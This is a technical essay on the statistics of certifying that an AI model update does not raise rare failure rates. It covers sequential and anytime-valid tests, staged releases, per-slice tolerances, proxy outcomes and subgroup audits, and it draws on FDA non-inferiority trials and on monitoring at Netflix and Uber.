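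Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) apply Wald's test to AI evaluations in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability being tested. They also found that several widely cited evaluations had reported a dangerous capability to be absent after too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

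The minimum number of trials for black-box tests applies to sequential tests too. Even if no trial fails, Wald's test certifies only after 3,270 trials, which is more than the zero-failure test needs. It saves trials compared with a fixed test that allows for failures, which runs all 6,300 trials even if none fails.

### A bet that certifies at 20

Wald's test is reliable if the developer follows the plan to the end. In a real release, someone may want to pause for a holiday or end the test because a competitor has launched a product. Anytime-valid tests stay within their error limit no matter how often people look at the data or why they stop.

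Ramdas and colleagues explain these tests as betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each trial against the claim that the candidate's failure rate is $p_0$ or more. The odds are set so that no strategy makes money on average if the claim is true. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If the claim is true, the gambler's average final wealth is at most 1 unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer who certifies the candidate when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of false certification. The gambler may change the size of the bets between trials, as long as each bet is placed before the trial's result.

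The likelihood ratio $L$ is one such score. If the true failure rate is $p_1$, no other bet makes the gambler's money grow faster in the long run. The developer has to choose $p_1$ without knowing the true rate, and the choice determines how many clean trials certify a bound of 1 in 1,000:

| Failure rate the bet assumes | Clean trials to reach 20 | Extra clean trials after each failure |
|---|---|---|
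| Zero | 2,995 | The score falls to zero for good |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 2,557 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,987 | 1,385 |

The first bet puts all the money on there being no failures, so it is the same as the zero-failure test. The others hold some money back, so they survive a failure but take longer to win. A gambler can also split the money among several bets. With half on each of the first two, a candidate with no failures passes after 3,139 trials, but one with a single failure needs about 6,650 clean trials, compared with 5,880 if all the money were on the second bet.

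A bet can also compare the candidate with the incumbent while both are in use. Lindon and colleagues mention an approach that uses each group's share of the events. Suppose both versions receive equal numbers of requests, and the tolerance allows the failure rate to double. If the candidate's failure rate is more than double the incumbent's, more than two thirds of all failures come from the candidate. A suitable bet multiplies the score by 1.5 whenever the incumbent fails and by 0.75 whenever the candidate fails. If the two versions are equally good, the score reaches 20 after a little over 50 failures on average. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes about 26,000 requests for each version. The comparison stays valid even if failures are more common at certain times of day, because both versions are in use at the same times.

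With 50 slices, each has its own score, and the developer certifies the candidate once every score has reached 20. By the intersection-union argument, the chance of false certification is still at most 5%, even though slices with heavy traffic pass long before those with light traffic.

Real traffic complicates the calculation because trials may not be independent. One person may send many requests, and Xie (2026) adds in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that people change what they ask in response to earlier answers. When Zhao and colleagues at Uber treated repeated events from the same person as independent, their sequential test raised too many false alarms. They divided users into ten random groups and estimated uncertainty by leaving out one group at a time, which brought the false alarm rate below 5% over a week of hourly checks.

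### Alarms in seconds, clearance much later

Netflix's results show how quickly a sequential test can catch a common fault. In one release, a software bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another, videos took longer to start, and the test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

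But the absence of an alarm does not certify that an update is no worse. Lindon and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a company releases the new version to everyone if the test finds no significant effect. Uber's monitoring algorithm likewise lets a release continue until it detects a significant difference. This is the "no significant harm found" rule, which is most lenient when there is little data. Uber partly addresses the problem with an optional schedule that widens use only when the test has a good chance of detecting a worsening of a chosen size.

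Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which clears the new version only when the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. By their formula, a tolerance of one percentage point at the 5% level guarantees a decision by about 1.3 million observations in each group. A tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000 raises that to about 550 million. These are upper limits, and the second is so high partly because the formula doesn't take into account that failures are rare. Even so, the method that raised an alarm in 11 seconds may need days or weeks to clear an update.

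### Exposing one slice and clearing all of them

A tester can disprove a no-regression claim with evidence from one bad slice but needs evidence from every slice to prove it, so the difference in the evidence needed grows with the number of slices. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) calculated the size of this difference in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*. Their result concerns the lowest of several averages, such as success rates, so it applies equally to the highest of several failure rates.

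Let $p_0$ be the bound that every slice must meet. The information one trial provides about whether a slice with failure rate $p$ meets it is

$$d(p, p_0) = p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

For a test that is wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction, the average number of trials $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge 2.65 \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{d(p_{\text{worst}},\,p_0)} & \text{if the worst slice exceeds the bound,}\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_s \frac{1}{d(p_s,\,p_0)} & \text{if every slice meets it.}\end{cases}$$

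For example, suppose the bound is 1 in 1,000 and the assistant fails on 5 in 1,000 medicine questions in Swahili. A tester who concentrates on those questions could expose the problem with about 650 trials. If the assistant fails only once in 10,000 requests in all 50 areas, clearing it takes at least 3,950 trials per area on average, or about 198,000 in total, which is about 300 times as many.

The tester usually doesn't know which slice is bad, so real tests need more than 650 trials. Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy sampling, named after Murphy's law. Before each trial, it draws a plausible set of failure rates in which at least one slice exceeds the bound, then tests the worst slice in that set. If a single worst slice exceeds the bound, nearly all trials eventually go to it. If every slice is good, the trials spread out in the proportions that clear them all fastest. During a staged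 release, a developer could use such a method to decide which conversations to grade first. However, when Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing benchmark questions to estimate a model's average score, random choice sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

The same asymmetry appears when testers look for unlisted groups of inputs on which the system does badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results and bets that some sizeable group of inputs falls below a required score. If the bet wins, the system has a fault, and the auditor sometimes needs as few as 20 observations to find it. An auditor who finds nothing has shown only that this search failed. Zhou and colleagues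 prove that passing the audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any fault that exists, and only as the testing budget grows without limit.

### How far use may widen after a clean record

Staged release also needs a rule for how quickly to widen use. Bishop and colleagues developed one for self-driving vehicles, which they call confidence bootstrapping. It gives the probability that the system will get through the next stage without an accident, rather than trying to show that the failure rate is below some tiny bound. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes an earlier version of the idea, in which regulators of a new aircraft type could first seek confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure would then support confidence in the next six months with a larger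 fleet.

The calculation starts from $P$, the probability, before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. It then applies conservative Bayesian inference with no other stated belief. Suppose the system has completed some amount of operation without an accident, and the developer wants it to operate for $k$ times that amount. The chance of at least one accident is then at most

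$$\max_{0\le x\le 1}\ \frac{(1-P)\,(x-x^{k+1})}{P+(1-P)\,x},$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. If $x$ is close to zero, the record has practically ruled out a faulty system. If $x$ is close to one, a faulty system fails so rarely that it will probably get through the next stage too. The worst case lies in between. For $P = 92\%$ and $k = 5$, it is at $x = 0.69$, where the risk is 4.8%.

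Bishop and colleagues give the initial confidence needed for a 95% chance that the next stage will be free of accidents:

| Length of the next stage, relative to the clean record | Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 4% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

The last row shows the limit of the method. When the next stage is much longer than the record, nearly all the confidence in that stage comes from what the developer believed at the start.

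Uber's example schedule fits these figures well. If the first day at 1% of traffic counts as 1 unit of operation, the second day adds 5 units, which is 5 times the record so far. The third, fourth and fifth days add 3.3, 1.9 and 1.3 times the record before each of them. A developer who is 92% confident at the start would therefore have at least 95% confidence in each step after the first. After the fifth day, the clean record would support about nine more days at full traffic.

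If use keeps growing, the same record covers less time. For a fleet that grows at a constant rate from zero, total operation grows with the square of elapsed time. With $k = 5$, a clean first year therefore supports confidence for $\sqrt{6}-1$, or about 1.45, more years instead of five. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That record would cover another ten years with the same five vehicles, but only ten months if the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the covered period above 15 months.

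The argument's weak point is the belief that a system may have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this belief plausible for simple safety monitors on vehicles that work in restricted places such as mines, but not for self-driving cars on public roads. A single accident would disprove it and reduce the supported confidence to zero. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant that already gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 requests.

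For complex systems, they suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure rate low enough to ignore for a while. For instance, a developer might be 92% confident that some kind of failure occurs less than once in 10 million requests. The table is then roughly right for the first 100,000 requests, because a system that fails once in 10 million requests has a 1% chance of failing in that period. After that, the developer needs new evidence that the rate is even lower.

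The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same from one stage to the next. A developer who updates the candidate during the release must start a new record or show that the change did no harm. A wider release can also bring in different users. Zhao and colleagues at Uber warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities may behave differently when the company releases it in every city.

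### Failures that users suffer

The obvious objection to testing during release is that users suffer the failures. In Wald's test with the rates above, a bad candidate fails two or three times on average before the test stops. This number depends on the ratio between the good and bad rates, not on how rare the failures are. If the bad rate were 1 in 100 million and the good rate a tenth of that, the average would still be two or three failures. Netflix can accept two or three interrupted films, but if each failure is a death, two or three people die on average before the test detects a bad candidate.

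Supporters can reply that any release of a bad candidate harms people, and that staging the release limits how many. Laboratory tests can also make the first stage safer. If they support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, a first stage of 1,000 conversations should cause at most one failure on average. The developer can decide beforehand whether that is acceptable if the failure is the worst the slice could produce. If even one failure is too many, as it may be when the harm is irreversible, the developer cannot use a staged release to get the missing evidence.

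Unreported failures make the test underestimate a candidate's failure rate. A person who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never find out it was wrong. If people report only one failure in ten, a candidate that fails once in 1,000 requests appears to fail once in 10,000, and Wald's test passes it 98% of the time. Late reports have a similar effect, because the test may certify the candidate before they arrive.

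Comparing the two versions side by side helps correct for underreporting. If users report one in ten failures for both versions, the new version's share of reported failures still matches its share of all failures, though the test needs ten times as many conversations. But an update may change how easily people notice mistakes. If the new version's wrong answers sound more convincing, users will report a smaller share of them, and the new version will look safer than it is.

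The developer can instead grade a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained. But if another language model does the grading, its provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect such changes. The developer keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and regularly has the model grade them again. A separate anytime-valid test checks whether the gap between the model's grades and the human ones has changed. If it has, an apparent improvement or decline in the assistant may come from a change in the grader.

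### Slices that fill slowly

Real use provides many conversations in total, but they are spread very unevenly across areas. If medicine questions in Swahili make up 1 in 10,000 conversations, the candidate must handle about 30 million conversations to get 2,995 trials on those questions. At the 1% stage of a service with 10 million conversations a day, this takes 300 days. Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take more than eight years. Lindon and colleagues met a milder form of this problem at Netflix, where tests took longer for rarely used devices, and patterns of use could change before the tests finished.

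A developer who moves to the next stage when the overall figures look good will therefore reach full release long before the small slices have enough data. Widening the release brings in data on those slices faster, but then everyone in them is using an uncertified version. Keeping the incumbent on those slices avoids that risk but stops the trials that would certify the candidate. Laboratory tests can supply the missing data only if the developer can write or collect thousands of realistic questions for each small slice.

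The developer could also send the candidate a larger share of the small slice's traffic. If the candidate handled half of all medicine questions in Swahili and 1% of everything else, the 2,995 trials would take six days instead of 300. But people who ask those questions would then be 50 times as likely as other users to get the untested version.

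## Whether safer systems are harder to certify

Several researchers have noticed that safer systems seem harder to test. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a model to write safer code, but 2,000 of its answers typically contained no failures, whether they came from before or after the training. They needed a few hundred thousand answers to confirm that the training had helped. Kaur writes that "null results become less informative, not more, as harm becomes rarer." Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that demanding human or superhuman safety from self-driving cars makes the problem worse. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) adds that engineers can still deal with rare failures in systems simple enough to calculate, such as offshore platforms, but not in traffic, which has too many possible situations.

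Whether an improvement makes the next update harder to certify depends on the claim. The 2,000 clean answers per version could not show which version failed less often, but they would be enough to show that the trained version fails at most 1.5 times in 1,000, and therefore that its failure rate is at most 1.5 in 1,000 higher than the other's.

### Staying below a fixed rate

If the developer claims that the candidate's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a safer candidate needs fewer trials for an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that fails once in 2,000 requests needs about 19,400 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. One that fails once in 10,000 needs about 4,740, with one failure allowed. For candidates that fail about once in 20,000 requests or less often, 2,995 trials are enough, with no failures allowed.

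In Liu and Feng's version of the problem, certification gets harder because the requirement gets stricter. They report that some commentators want self-driving cars to be between 2 and 100 times safer than human drivers, which could mean less than one death per 10 billion miles. Showing that takes about 30 billion miles without a death, even for a car that never crashes, compared with 275 million for the human rate. For any given requirement, though, a safer car passes sooner. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post about testing robotaxis, makes this point about a car ten times better than human drivers. It adds that the real goal is to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers.

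### Allowing a fixed increase

Now suppose the developer claims that the candidate's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the incumbent's. If both versions fail at rate $p$ and each gets $n$ separate trials, the measured difference has a variance of about $2p/n$. For a 5% limit on false certification and 80% power, $\varepsilon$ must be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, so

$$n \approx \frac{2p\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{12.4\,p}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

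With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the comparison requires about 122,000 trials per version if both fail once in 100 requests, and 12,400 if both fail once in 1,000. The number of trials falls in proportion to the failure rate because rarer failures add less noise to the comparison.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives only 1,240 trials, which is too few because this tolerance requires at least about 3,000 trials without a failure. At rates this low, the developer can show that the candidate's rate is below the tolerance without comparing it to the incumbent's.

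### Ruling out a doubling

The paradox is real if the developer claims that the candidate fails at most, say, twice as often as the incumbent. Suppose again that both versions fail at rate $p$, so that each fails $\lambda = np$ times on average. When failures are rare, the variance of the number of failures $X$ is also about $\lambda$. Near its average, $\ln X \approx \ln\lambda + (X-\lambda)/\lambda$, which gives

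$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln X) \approx \frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2} = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts therefore has a variance of $2/\lambda$. For equally good versions the true log ratio is zero, and the limit is $\ln 2$. The same error limit and power as before require

$$\ln 2 = (1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\,(2.487)^2}{(\ln 2)^2} \approx 26.$$

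To rule out a doubling of the failure rate $p$, the test needs about 26 failures from each version, however small $p$ is. Collecting them takes about $26/p$ trials per version. This agrees with the betting test for a staged release, which needed a little over 50 failures in total. Ruling out a 50% increase takes about 75 failures per version, and ruling out a 10% increase takes about 1,360.

The table gives the number of trials per version for an 80% chance of passing when both versions are equally good.

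| Failure rate of both versions | Candidate below 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 worse | At most twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Claim is false | 122,000 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Passes at most 5% of the time | 12,400 | 26,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,740 (candidate only) | 4,740 (candidate only) | 260,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,995 (candidate only) | 2,995 (candidate only) | 2.6 million |

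If the incumbent's rate is 1 in 1,000, doubling it is the same as adding 1 in 1,000, yet ruling out the doubling takes twice as many trials. This is partly because the limit is twice the incumbent's measured rate, which doubles any error in that measurement. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. If 5% of patients do badly on the old treatment and the limit for the new one is 10%, a clinical trial needs 400 patients per group to test the difference and 832 per group to test the ratio.

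The ratio is hard to test when the incumbent is safe. If the candidate fails at least twice as often as the incumbent, at least two thirds of all failures are the candidate's, and the chance that the first three are all the incumbent's is at most 1 in 27. So even a flawless candidate can pass only after the incumbent has failed three times. If the incumbent fails once in 100,000 requests, three failures take 300,000 incumbent trials on average.

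A developer who already knows the incumbent's failure rate from its logs can turn the claim into a cap of twice that rate. At 1 in 100,000, an equally good candidate then needs about 970,000 trials, and the incumbent needs none. The number still grows as the incumbent gets safer. (In Salako and colleagues' model, the required trials grew for a different reason, because a long clean record made the worst prior less favourable to the candidate.)

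With 50 slices, the test on each slice needs 99.6% power, which raises the number of failures required per version in each slice from 26 to about 77. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, each version needs 385 million trials across all 50 slices.

Drug regulators already plan trials by counting failures. From 2008, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a 1.8-fold increase in cardiovascular risk before approval, and sometimes a 1.3-fold increase afterwards (FDA, 2018). SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide, was to continue until at least 122 patients had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The formula above also gives 122 events in total for a ratio of 1.8, with a 2.5% error limit and 90% power. For a ratio of 1.3, it gives 611.

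The trial needed only 3,297 patients because it recruited people at high risk, 83% of whom already had cardiovascular disease. The 2008 guidance recommended recruiting such patients. The main trials of an earlier drug, liraglutide, had excluded people with significant cardiovascular disease. An AI developer could likewise test on requests where failures are more common, but it would have to argue that an update changes the failure rate by the same factor on ordinary requests.

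### When one failure outweighs a clean run

Kaur's remark about null results also depends on a ratio, $r$, which is the acceptable failure rate divided by the elevated rate $p$. The calculation behind the remark keeps $r$ fixed while both rates shrink. If $p$ instead stays at 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate falls from 1 in 2,000 to almost zero, the evidence from 520 prompts without a failure rises from 0.375 to 0.75 bits.

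For a fixed ratio, Kaur calculates a crossing rate at which a clean run and a single observed failure carry equal evidence. A clean run of $n$ prompts moves the log odds towards safety by about $np(1-r)$. One failure moves them the other way by about $\ln(1/r) - np(1-r)$, because the failure itself is $1/r$ times as likely at the elevated rate, while the other prompts were still clean. The two are equal when

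$$p^{\times} = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}.$$

For 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, this is 1.33 in 1,000.

| Elevated rate | Evidence from a clean run (bits) | Evidence from one failure (bits) | Rate that one failure favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 | 2.77 | Acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 | 0.88 | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Elevated |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.963 | Elevated |
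| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | Elevated |

A single failure favours the acceptable rate only when the elevated rate is above 2.67 in 1,000, twice the crossing rate. When the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model has that rate, while a run with no failures lowers them by less than 3%. The developer will therefore learn very little from such a test unless it finds a failure.

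A larger test lowers the crossing rate, to about 7 in a million for 100,000 prompts. Kaur also points out that testers can show the model is capable of a failure by reproducing it, but they can't show it is incapable of that failure from a run in which none occurs.

### Why tolerances turn into ratios

As systems improve, a fixed tolerance becomes very large relative to their failure rate. If the incumbent fails once in 100,000 requests, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows a candidate that fails 101 times as often, and few developers would want to describe that as no regression.

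The FDA changed its approach for this reason when it assessed drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials showed that streptokinase prevented at least 2.1 deaths per 100 patients. The agency allowed a new drug, reteplase, to lose at most half of that benefit, so its maker had to rule out an increase of 1.05 percentage points in mortality. But heart attack patients were becoming less likely to die even without these drugs. If their mortality halved and streptokinase still prevented the same share of deaths, it would save only about 1.05 lives per 100 patients, and a new drug could lose the whole benefit and still pass. The agency therefore used a ratio for a later drug, tenecteplase. Its maker had to rule out mortality more than 1.14 times that of the comparison drug, and the trial ruled out anything above 1.104 times.

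When a trial has fewer failures than its planners expected, a fixed tolerance can produce a misleading pass. Quartagno and colleagues cite ISAR-SAFE, a trial that met its planned limit on the difference even though its data were consistent with a threefold increase in risk. The trial's investigators decided not to claim non-inferiority. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that recalculating the tolerance from the actual event rates changed the outcome of one trial in four. It suggests using both an absolute and a relative tolerance.

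Missed failures have a similar effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* notes this effect when researchers lose track of patients. Missed failures shrink the measured difference between two groups, but they don't change the ratio if the same share of failures is missed in both.

However, the cost of a large sample can lead researchers to allow a larger increase in harm. In *Conservative management without routine bailout stent for non-flow-limiting dissection after DCB angioplasty*, a heart trial, researchers expected serious events in 7% to 8% of patients and allowed an increase of ten percentage points, partly to avoid an unrealistically large sample. With that tolerance, the event rate could more than double, and the trial needed only 100 patients per group.

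AI developers also tend to describe safety in ratios. According to Kaur, the most common improvement claimed in safety reports is a 50% reduction in harm.

### How much a doubling matters

Quartagno and colleagues observe that many investigators think a rise in the share of patients harmed from 5% to 10% is worse than a rise from 45% to 50%, though both harm 50 more patients in every 1,000. One justification is that a ratio is more likely to hold for other outcomes too. A doubling may also mean that something in the system has broken, which is worth investigating even if the harm so far is small. But that doesn't mean a developer should have to rule out every doubling before release.

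A service might handle 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are medicine questions in Swahili. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100,000 of these questions, doubling that rate adds three or four dangerous answers a year. In a slice with a million requests a day, the same change adds about 3,650 failures a year. If those failures are badly formatted tables, the developer can reasonably ignore them and worry about the three or four dangerous answers. But if they are dangerous answers too, the larger slice is a thousand times more urgent.

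A developer could therefore set each tolerance by the expected harm. If a slice receives $V_s$ requests a year and the developer will accept at most $B_s$ extra failures, then

$$\varepsilon_s = \frac{B_s}{V_s}, \qquad \text{clean trials needed} \approx \frac{3V_s}{B_s}.$$

$B_s$ should be smaller for more serious failures. The FDA likewise wants stricter limits for irreversible outcomes such as death, and accepts looser ones when a new drug has other important advantages. If the developer allows ten extra dangerous answers a year on the Swahili questions, the tolerance is 2.7 in 100,000 and the test needs at least 109,500 clean trials. If the developer allows fewer than three, the test needs more clean trials than the slice has requests in a year.

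This rule can be unfair to small groups. If only a tenth as many people asked medicine questions in Swahili, allowing the same ten extra failures would expose each of them to ten times the added risk. A developer who objects to this also needs to limit the added risk per request.

Quartagno and colleagues propose a compromise called the "non-inferiority frontier", a curve that sets the tolerance in advance for every possible incumbent failure rate. One version keeps the test's power roughly constant. For rare failures, it limits the difference between the square roots of the two versions' failure rates. If the curve allows a rise from 1 to 2 failures in 1,000, the test needs about 18,000 trials per version at any failure rate, but when the incumbent fails once in 100,000 trials, the curve allows a 26-fold increase. Adjusting the tolerance after seeing the incumbent's results can slightly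 raise the risk of false certification, so Quartagno and colleagues suggest a stricter error limit.

*The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* reports that its researchers rejected that curve for their own trial because using it would have required 32% more patients. Instead, they worked with clinicians to choose a tolerance of ten percentage points if at least 9% of patients on the standard treatment had a viral rebound, eight points if 5% did, and five points if 1% did. Even the five-point tolerance allows the rebound rate to rise sixfold, from 1% to 6%.

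An AI developer could use a simpler rule that lets an update double the failure rate or raise it by 1 in 10,000, whichever is larger. If the developer decides beforehand which limit to test, the number of trials needed peaks at about 180,000 per version, when the current version fails roughly once in 7,000 requests. It then falls towards 30,000 as both versions get safer. Permitted increases can still add up over many updates, since ten doublings multiply the failure rate by about 1,000.

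### Counting milder failures instead

Another option is to count a more common event as a proxy for serious failures. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that a car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. At the human rates in the RAND report, people drive about 2.4 billion miles for every 26 deaths, but only 34 million for every 26 reported injuries.

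*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) suggests using near-collisions and more frequent hazards as evidence about the rarest ones. Liu and Feng want near-misses in the training data as well, because a car can learn from the crashes it avoided. For a language model, a stricter grader could count borderline answers as failures, which Kaur notes can raise the measured rate enough to make a category testable. (Amplification tries to produce more of the serious failures themselves, so it is not a proxy in this sense.)

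Measuring a proxy can greatly reduce the number of patients a medical study needs. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* cites an estimate that a study of coronary stents needs 150 to 300 patients if it measures a proxy, and 1,500 to 3,000 if it measures clinical outcomes. Trials can also count more kinds of events. The *OPTIA-AF trial*, which compares treatments to prevent blood clots, includes heart attacks in its main outcome because low event rates had been a problem in recent trials. The FDA permits such combinations to reduce a trial's size, but warns against including events that the comparison drug does not affect or that matter little to patients.

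That warning matters for AI tests. Suppose the incumbent has 99 mild failures for every serious one. If a candidate has the same number of mild failures but 100 times as many serious ones, the total rises from 100 to 199, which is less than double. A test that rules out a doubling of all failures could therefore miss a hundredfold increase in serious ones. A limit on the rate of all failures also limits the rate of serious ones, but only to that same rate.

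Serious failures may rise while milder ones fall. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, describe a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). Other research found the same pattern among airlines. The blowout at BP's Macondo well killed 11 people after six years supposedly without incidents or injuries. A good record on minor failures can therefore be misleading. These figures don't prove that minor accidents make anyone safer, because they cover reported incidents, and a workplace that hides minor accidents may also be dangerous in other ways.

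An AI developer who grades every answer avoids the reporting problem, but an update can still make one kind of failure rarer and the other more common. If an update makes an assistant more confident, the assistant may give fewer vague answers about medicines but more wrong doses. This is especially likely if the developer has trained the model to reduce the milder failures.

Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, where a proxy supports a claim about a serious outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. The rate of serious failures is the rate of mild ones multiplied by the number of serious failures per mild one. Suppose the developer has shown that mild failures rose by at most 20%. To rule out a doubling of serious failures, they must also show that the number of serious failures per mild one rose by at most two thirds. Measuring this ratio directly takes about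 47 serious failures from each version, more than the 26 needed to rule out the doubling without a proxy.

A proxy therefore saves trials only if earlier updates have shown that it works. The developer needs a series of past updates in which measured changes in mild failures predicted measured changes in serious ones. Slices with many mild failures can also have many serious ones in every version, even if an update moves the two in opposite directions, so that pattern isn't enough evidence. The developer also needs dozens of serious failures from each past update. They can collect these on busy slices or from early, less safe versions, but then have to assume that the same relationship holds on small slices and in later versions.

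## Whether the tested slices stand for real use

All five views make assumptions about where the trials come from. A certificate for a fixed list of slices covers only that list, amplification starts from prompts the developer chose, and a staged release begins with the users who receive the candidate first. Most of the calculations also treat trials as independent draws from the use the claim covers. If these assumptions are wrong, a clean record supports a weaker claim, and sometimes none.

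### Slices that nobody listed

Suppose a developer describes each request by ten attributes, such as its language, topic and length, and each attribute has four possible values. That gives $4^{10}$ combinations, or just over a million. Showing that every combination fails less than once in 1,000 requests would take about 3.1 billion trials without a failure, or 2,995 for each combination. Testing only pairs of values would take far fewer, because each trial counts towards 45 of the 720 possible pairs. If all values are equally common and unrelated, about 48,000 trials would give every pair the 2,995 it needs.

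*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows why combinations of traits matter, using a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors varied considerably from group to group when the researchers divided patients by age and race together, rather than by only one of them.

A certificate for a large slice does put some limit on the groups inside it, even if nobody has listed them. If the slice fails at most once in 1,000 requests, a group that makes up 1% of it can fail at most once in 10, because the group can't have more failures than the whole slice. Li and colleagues tighten this weak limit by considering only groups that a chosen set of attributes can define. Let $q(t)$ be the failure rate that only a share $t$ of use exceeds. Among all groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of use, the worst has a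 failure rate of

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(t)\,dt,$$

which is the average over the worst $\alpha$ of use. For example, suppose 5% of use fails 10 times in 1,000 and the rest fails 0.5 times in 1,000. The worst group with a 5% share fails 10 times in 1,000, but the worst with a 20% share fails only 2.9 times, because three quarters of it has to come from the better requests. A developer can also report the smallest share for which the worst case is acceptable. With a limit of 3 in 1,000, that share is 19%.

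To estimate $W_\alpha$, Li and colleagues train a second model to predict failures from the attributes, average its worst predictions on fresh data, and correct for its errors. Their bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so getting the same precision for groups half as large takes about four times as much data. The second model also needs enough failures to learn from, and 30,000 requests with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 contain only about 30 failures.

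Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give every group its own bound, with all the bounds correct at once 95% of the time. They redraw the test data at random many times and record the largest gap, over all groups, between the redrawn results and the original ones. These gaps determine the margins, with wider ones for smaller groups. The collection of groups can even be infinite, provided that its groups have simple shapes, such as ranges of a variable. (The formal condition is a finite VC dimension, which limits how intricately the groups can divide up the data.)

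In one of their examples, a model gives a range of likely answers that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. From 4,000 data points, they could say with 95% confidence that the range contained the true answer at least 80.2% of the time in every group that spanned a fifth of the input variable's range.

The method doesn't work for a test without failures, because redrawing the results never produces a failure. Every gap is then zero, and the method would put every group's failure rate at exactly zero. Cherian and Candès exclude this case by assuming that results vary within at least one group. Power can also be low when groups are close to the limit. In a simulation with 1,600 data points, they tried to certify the groups where the range contained the true answer more than 90% of the time, but certified only 6% of them.

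### What a search for bad slices finds and misses

Showing that one slice is bad takes less evidence than showing that none are, so a developer can also use software to search for slices where the system does badly. Cherian and Candès suggest using half of the data to find suspicious groups, for example with a decision tree, and the other half to test them. Testing the groups on the first half would be misleading, because the search picks out groups that did badly there partly by chance.

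Even a search through a few recorded attributes can be useful. Earlier criticism of COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, had focused on race. Cherian and Candès checked combinations of race, sex and age in the records of 6,781 people. They found that in nearly every group under 25, the software wrongly labelled people high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average.

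Rare failures are harder to find this way. Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 requests overall but 20 times in 1,000 on an unlisted slice that makes up 0.5% of use. With 30,000 graded requests, each half of the data contains about 75 from that slice. There is a 22% chance that the first half has no failures there, in which case the search can't detect the problem. Even if the search picks out exactly the right slice, confirming the problem at the 5% level takes at least two failures from that slice in the second half, and the chance of that is only 44%.

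*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, produced imprecise estimates for small patient groups with few events and may have lacked the power to detect differences. It also notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups, so the worst-performing group may simply be the hardest to predict. A no-regression claim partly avoids this second problem because it compares two versions on the same group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats each combination of attributes as a hypothesis to test and acknowledges that results for extremely small groups remain uncertain.

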